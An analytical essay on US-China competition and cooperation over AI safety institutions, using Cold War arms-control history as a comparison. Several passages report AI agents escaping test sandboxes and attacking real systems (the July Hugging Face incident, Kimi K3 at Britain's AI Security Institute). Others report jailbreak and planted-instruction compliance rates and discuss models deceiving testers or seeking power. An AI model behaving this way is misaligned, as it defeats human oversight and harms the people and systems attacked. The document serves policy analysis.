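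In May 1961, Kennedy committed the United States to a moon landing, and weeks later he suggested going together with the Soviet Union. Khrushchev was interested at first but then wanted a disarmament agreement first, according to ZNetwork. Kennedy wrote again in March 1962, and that June the two countries agreed on modest projects involving weather satellites and maps of the Earth's magnetic field. *Russ praise president's U.N. speech* (Smith, 1963) reported that in September 1963 Kennedy publicly proposed a joint expedition to the moon and called for a "contest of achievement" to replace the Cold War.

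Khrushchev turned down Kennedy's proposal for a joint moon flight because it might reveal Soviet military technology. Khrushchev's son Sergei said in 1997 that his father had changed his mind by early November 1963, but this is one person's memory more than 30 years later. Kennedy died that month. In December, Congress barred spending on a joint moon landing without its consent, so an agreement would have faced trouble in Washington too.

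The moon race continued until Americans landed in July 1969. The Soviet moon rocket failed in all four of its test flights, and the Soviet Union turned to space stations. The two governments agreed to fly together only in May 1972, after the race was over. Relations between them had improved, and both wanted spacecraft that could dock so that each could rescue the other's crews.

On 17 July 1975, an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz in orbit, and the crews visited each other over almost two days. Engineers who had worked in secrecy a few years earlier had to exchange drawings and visit one another's training centres. But the flight created no permanent organisation, and the two countries didn't fly people together again until the 1990s, when they used an improved version of the shared docking system.

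The arms race continued during preparations for the flight. The United States roughly doubled its strategic warheads in the first half of the 1970s by fitting several to each missile. In January 1975, six months before launch, Soviet controllers reportedly test-fired a cannon on a military space station.

ZNetwork compares Kennedy's proposals for a joint moon mission with China's recent offers to cooperate on AI, and hopes the United States will respond. The history gives some reason for doubt, because the mission would have been most valuable while the race was undecided, and at that time neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was willing to share its technology.

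### Two plans that failed

The most ambitious attempt to end the nuclear arms race came in June 1946, before the Soviet Union had a bomb, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control everything needed for nuclear weapons, starting with the uranium mines. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. Kennedy cited the Baruch Plan in 1961 as proof of American good faith.

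The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy the bombs before agreeing on inspections. The American plan would have opened Soviet mines and laboratories to inspection while only the United States had the bomb. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed with no assurance that the Soviet Union wasn't secretly building a bomb, as it in fact was. The United States also tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. A United Nations commission approved the American plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

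Some historians blame the failure of the Baruch Plan on Baruch's terms, particularly the clause on the veto. David Holloway, who studied the Soviet bomb programme, thought Stalin would probably have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans did. The small steps Osgood proposed might have reduced the risk of going first, but they could not have helped if one side was determined to catch up.

In July 1955, Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the superpowers would let each other photograph their territory from the air so that neither would fear a surprise attack. The proposal failed within two weeks. Its terms were the same for both sides, but the Soviet Union would have revealed more because it was much more secretive. American spy planes began flying over Soviet territory without permission the next year. More than 20 countries revived the idea in a 1992 treaty, after the Cold War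 had ended. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

### Redirection, parallel cooperation and luck

| Case | Contest before and after | Main reasons for the turn | What remained | Did the nuclear arms race slow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | National bombs; international ownership proposed | No turn | Nothing | No |
| Atoms for Peace, 1953 | Bombs; then bombs and reactors | Prestige and fear of war | IAEA | No |
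| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Territory; then research | Shared science, little military value | Treaty with inspections | No |
| Peace race, 1961 | Weapons; then weapons and disarmament offers | Fear of war and world opinion | ACDA, until 1999 | No |
| Test ban, 1963 | Tests in the open; then underground | Fallout, Cuba and China | Treaty | Barely |
| Tactical withdrawals, 1991 | Deploying weapons; then removing them | Soviet collapse | No body to verify them | Yes, sharply |
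| Apollo–Soyuz, 1975 | First to the moon; then a joint flight | The race was over | Docking system and contacts | No |

Only Antarctica clearly shows rivals replacing one contest with another. In 1991 the weapons disappeared quickly because the contest itself was ending.

Even this mixed record probably overstates how often cooperation succeeds, because people remember the initiatives that produced a treaty or a joint space mission and forget many that were shelved. McDonnell reduces this bias by choosing a failure, a success and a case that began well and then collapsed. He concludes that nuclear cooperation is more likely when neither side expects to gain on the other, leaders think in years or decades, and cheating is hard to hide. Three cases can't prove a general rule, but the Antarctic Treaty meets all three conditions and the Baruch Plan met hardly any. George Downs, David Rocke and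 Peter Barsoom offered a less encouraging explanation for successful agreements in 1996, arguing that countries often comply with treaties because the treaties require little that they wouldn't have done anyway.

The Cold War is a biased sample, since historians can study it only because it didn't end in a nuclear war. Goodby, who was in government during the Cuban missile crisis, thought luck played a big part in avoiding one.

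Ferguson is more hopeful about cooperation on AI. He argues that the Soviet Union wouldn't discuss limits on its arsenal until it had caught up, but that China has reason to negotiate now because it is behind and vulnerable. In the test-ban talks, Khrushchev accepted a ban that other countries could monitor from a distance but refused the inspections that would have exposed his weakness. A country that is behind in AI might likewise accept bans on activities that outsiders can detect, but keep foreign evaluators away from its models.

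## The United States and China as competitors on AI safety

American and Chinese companies build almost all of the most capable AI models, so how well those two countries supervise their developers matters to everyone else. Their governments already compete over models, chips and influence. They can also compete over safety institutions, but only if their leaders think a country can adopt safeguards without falling behind.

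### Can a country in a race afford safeguards?

On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI.

People who share this view argue that the country with the best models will gain a lasting military and economic advantage. They also argue that rules slow developers down, so a country that regulates will lose the lead to one that doesn't. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has handled AI talks with China, told CNBC that Chinese models are dangerous and that the best protection is for American labs to stay at the frontier. He has also argued that China discusses AI with the United States only because the United States is ahead.

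Bessent's point about defence is hard to answer, because no American law can make a Chinese model safe. But his claim that every AI-based attack comes from Chinese models is wrong, since OpenAI's agents carried out the July attack on Hugging Face. A large lead also suggests that the United States has time for some testing. Trump put the lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If he is right, a 30-day test before a release would use up at most a twelfth of it, and less if the developer kept working on its next model during the test.

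Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the case for deregulation the "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he argues that it depends on three assumptions, all of them false:

- **A lead lasts.** Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
- **Regulation slows innovation a great deal.** He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that companies often find them helpful.
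- **The winner of an unregulated race is safer.** He expects the opposite, beginning with cyberattacks and disinformation. Later, small groups could get help with biological weapons, and in the end the competitors might deploy systems that nobody can control.

The first reply is strong but incomplete. Test scores cover released models, and a developer may have a better one in private. A lead of a few months could also matter a great deal if AI began to speed up its own development. The second reply relies heavily on research into environmental rules, where innovation has usually recovered only part of the cost. The third is the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on measuring the lead. An unguarded American model can help America's enemies too, if they steal it or use it.

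In terms of the two-state game, Abiri claims that leaders overestimate the cost of regulation (c) and the value of the lead (g). With c = 2, g = 3 and h = 2, both states choose weak institutions. If regulation actually costs only 0.5 and the lead is worth only 1, h exceeds c + g and both states choose strong institutions without any reward. Better information would be enough to stop the race to the bottom in that case. If the lead is in fact worth 3, better information won't change either government's choice.

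In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would build safeguards because it fears accidents at home, whatever the other does. He expects neither a binding agreement nor a race to the bottom. Talks between the two countries would help both build better safeguards, for instance by letting them share ways to test whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade its operator's control.

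Such exchanges are risky because knowing how to test for a dangerous ability can help someone create it. Sheehan suggests weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. If it makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to have it.

Parallel safety still requires the fear of harm to outweigh the combined cost of safeguards and value of the lead. If h were 4, both states would keep weak institutions, because c + g is 5. But if shared methods cut the cost of a strong institution from 2 to 0.5, the total would fall to 3.5 and both states would adopt strong ones. Talks might also change what each government expects of the other. Sheehan points out that without information, leaders will assume that their rival has abandoned safety. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where racing and restraint are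 both stable, that assumption could be enough to start a race.

### What China has built

China's record is evidence against the claim that a country that regulates AI will lose the race to develop it. Sheehan describes China's AI rules, which regulators introduced over four years, as the most extensive and detailed in the world, and says they did not dramatically slow innovation. Companies must register and test many models before offering them to the public. They must also label AI-generated content, and strict rules apply to companion chatbots. But nobody knows how fast Chinese AI would have advanced without these rules, and the early ones mainly protected the state's control of information. The 2023 rules on generative AI also exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so a developer can use a dangerous model internally without triggering them.

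Chinese officials have paid growing attention to the risk that people could lose control of AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces this through the first two versions of a national safety framework. In the first, from September 2024, the drafters wrote that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. In the second, a year later, they added that AI might undergo a sudden leap in intelligence before doing so, and they made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles.

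National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, no longer treats self-improving AI as a distant possibility. According to its preface, AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and people need to watch whether the speed and direction of AI will escape human foresight and control. The framework keeps the principle about loss of control and adds a long appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. But the committee also calls innovation and development the "first priority", so the framework isn't a plan to slow AI down.

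The framework isn't law either. In an interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a measuring stick that regulators can hold against a company. He adds that following it may earn a company its customers' trust. A voluntary document can strongly influence companies in China because they depend on good relations with officials, but outsiders can't easily tell which parts the regulators insist on.

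China may adopt binding rules for AI agents before it passes a general AI law. In a May 2026 policy, three government bodies identified "operational loss of control" as a danger and told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and reverse an agent's improper actions. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, China is also drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, said the national standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

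China's general AI law has moved more slowly. The government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft, but the plan for 2025 did not. In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, a foreign ministry official, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees the internet, is the main regulator. China's nearest equivalent to an AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and in its first months it mostly represented China in discussions abroad. Its members do serious technical work, but the association has no central staff of testers like the British institute's.

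### An organisation with 29 founders

China has been more ambitious abroad. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and that November Xi promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders as a body that could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Besides China, they included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and a dozen Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The United States did not join, and China is the only founder with leading frontier developers.

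WAICO is an independent organisation of governments based in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and to ensure that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction", according to the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). That summary mentions no power to test models, inspect regulators or penalise members. Judging by that summary, WAICO is much weaker than the certifying body that Trager and colleagues proposed, though it could grow stronger, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did.

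For now, outsiders can't judge the quality of a country's safety institutions from its membership in WAICO, because even a government with no AI regulator could sign the agreement. China gains influence and a reputation for sharing AI with poorer countries, and it would keep both even if the organisation never examined a model.

### The American federal record

The American federal government has avoided binding rules while keeping its testers. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump cancelled that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His administration's July Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, attacked state regulation, but it also recommended research into how models work and how to control them, and recommended that agencies prepare for AI incidents. It proposed selling allies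 complete packages of American chips, models and software so that they would not buy from rivals.

The plan gave CAISI, the federal testing centre, a direct role in the rivalry by assigning it to evaluate Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with several American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their task. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI.

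That is the clearest case of either government competing on safety, but CAISI compared products rather than the two governments' regulators. CAISI also has a duty to promote American AI, so a foreign buyer might want a British or Singaporean institute to repeat the tests. Still, the measurements are specific enough for others to check, and DeepSeek could respond by building a model that refuses more malicious requests.

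The table compares the two countries' national arrangements at the end of 2026.

| | China | United States, federal level |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Compulsory for public chatbots | Voluntary agreements with CAISI |
| Main national text on frontier dangers | Framework 3.0, not binding | White House accord, not binding |
| General law | Under study | Bill in Congress |
| AI agents | Compulsory standard in preparation | No compulsory standard |
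| Preferred forum abroad | United Nations and WAICO | Direct talks, with no global regulator |

China has more binding rules, but outsiders know less about how officials apply them. American companies publish more and have begun to admit independent evaluators, a step China has not proposed. Each country could therefore correctly claim to be ahead on some functions.

Some of the new American bodies are military. On 30 September 2026, one day after Trump and six companies signed the accord, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Frudd adds that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement in such systems, and that neither has passed.

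### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, and they agreed on its form at their second summit, in Washington in September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange by November and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel and the dialogue in a one-page statement.

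Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define "incident". American officials had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. Such a system might cover an AI agent that breaks into a power company, but perhaps not a model that deceives its testers in a laboratory, even though the deception could be the earlier warning.

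The White House also limited what the talks could become. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he didn't want to open up American AI to China while the United States was so far ahead. Before the summit, he had written that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and claimed China agreed. Xi instead spoke at the White House of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

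Bessent described a more useful agenda in a New York speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sheehan had recommended a similar agenda in July.

The third summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes China's official account, in which Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The next day, Trump announced that the two countries would adopt "joint guardrails". This was a marked change, as he had previously said that regulation would help China win. KJZZ's *Trump touts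 meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details or dates. He later told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

Bessent said on CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes and not to let it act alone in major military operations. Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and it is known only from Bessent's account of a conversation. The agreement he described is broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which was that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

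The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. The dispute over chips could get in the way. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China threatened to retaliate. Sheehan warns against trading chip access for AI safeguards, because a government that adopts safeguards only to get chips will probably implement them half-heartedly. Belfield's proposal relies on such a trade, since it would make access to chips conditional on good regulation.

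### Has either side answered the other's institutions?

If the two countries were in a race to the top, one would sometimes build or improve a safety institution because the other had done so. The most likely example is the association China founded in 2025, after the British and American institutes, but a wish to take part in international discussions explains it at least as well as a wish to outdo the United States. China had joined the Bletchley summit, and several other countries were founding institutes at the same time.

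The safety framework looks even less like a response, because the committee has published a new version every September, in or around China's national cybersecurity week, regardless of what the United States was doing. WAICO has a closer link to the rivalry, since China proposed it three days after the American Action Plan came out. But governments need more than three days to prepare such a proposal, and China had announced its general approach to global AI governance in 2023.

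Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold an AI dialogue, two months before 28 countries joined China as partners at the signing in Shanghai. The dates therefore don't support the claim by Chinese commentators, reported by Asia Times (2026), that the Trump administration wanted talks because the signing made it fear China was winning.

There is better evidence that each side reacts to the other's models. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior Chinese internet regulator, called for vigilance against frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model as threats to Chinese infrastructure and demanded stronger AI security. Bessent says similar things about Chinese models. In the game's terms, both governments seem to respond more to the expected harm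 *h* than to any reward for having the better institution.

A good example on AI safety has less influence on rivals who suspect the motives behind it. When American AI executives called for a slower pace in September, China Daily described the call as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Global Times, another state newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook". Such calls might press a rival company in California to be more careful, but they can also convince officials in Beijing that Americans want to hold China back.

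### What other countries choose

Rivalry could still improve safety institutions if other countries preferred to deal with whichever power had better ones. There is little sign so far that they do. WAICO's founders had no inspection results or ratings of Chinese regulators to go by, and the signing seems to have been about development as much as safety. Indonesia, for example, sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs, according to EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

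In early 2025, Italy's privacy authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot because of how the company handled personal data, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices over security concerns. These decisions show that a developer can lose customers when governments don't trust it. But the three governments were worried mainly about who would receive their data, and a developer could address that without doing anything to prevent a catastrophe.

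Access often matters more than the quality of safety testing. After the July attack, Hugging Face studied the intrusion with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work. The safeguards on those models lost their developers a user during a security emergency. A government could make the same choice, especially as Trump said in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. A country that wants computing power on its own soil may then turn to China even if it thinks American testing is better.

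Sellers would be rewarded for safety only if a buyer were large enough to influence them and able to judge what it was buying. The members of WAICO could ask for proof that Chinese developers test the open-weight models they export, and American allies could ask for the same kind of proof about the packages they buy. So far, neither China nor the United States has offered its customers such proof.

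### Secrecy and military AI

Even a government with excellent safeguards would find it hard to show its main rival how good they are. A detailed test report can reveal what a model can do, how the developer trained it and where it fails. Better tests make this problem worse because they reveal more. Trump has been reluctant to open up American AI, much as the leader in any technological race would be.

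Armies have further reasons for secrecy. If a country disclosed how its targeting system had failed in tests, an enemy could use those weaknesses to fool it. Both countries' civilian safety efforts also fail to cover much of their military AI, where incentives favour speed. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

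The Shenzhen understanding is especially hard to check. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Even if an inspector watched an officer approve every strike that an AI recommended, a software update could remove that step the next day. If the step remained, an officer who received 300 recommendations an hour would still have only 12 seconds for each, which is hardly enough time to exercise judgement.

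The incident channel has a similar weakness. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers by accident, a quick message could stop China from treating it as an attack. But a government that had ordered such an attack could send the same message. China would therefore want records of what the agents did and who had instructed them, and those records might expose the model's abilities. The two countries would have to decide before an emergency which records they would hand over.

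Sheehan proposes relying on confidence instead of trust. An official can't prove good intentions, but experts can usually tell after a few hours of conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a danger. These conversations provide modest but useful evidence that people in the other government know how to build a safeguard, though not that their leaders will let them use it.

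Open-weight models offer a way to learn more without exposing secrets, because foreign testers don't need Beijing's permission to examine Chinese ones. In August 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Chinese testers can't examine the leading American models in the same way, because their developers keep them closed. But American and Chinese testers could separately examine the same open-weight model and compare the flaws they find. Each side would see how good the other's testers are without having to hand over an unreleased model.
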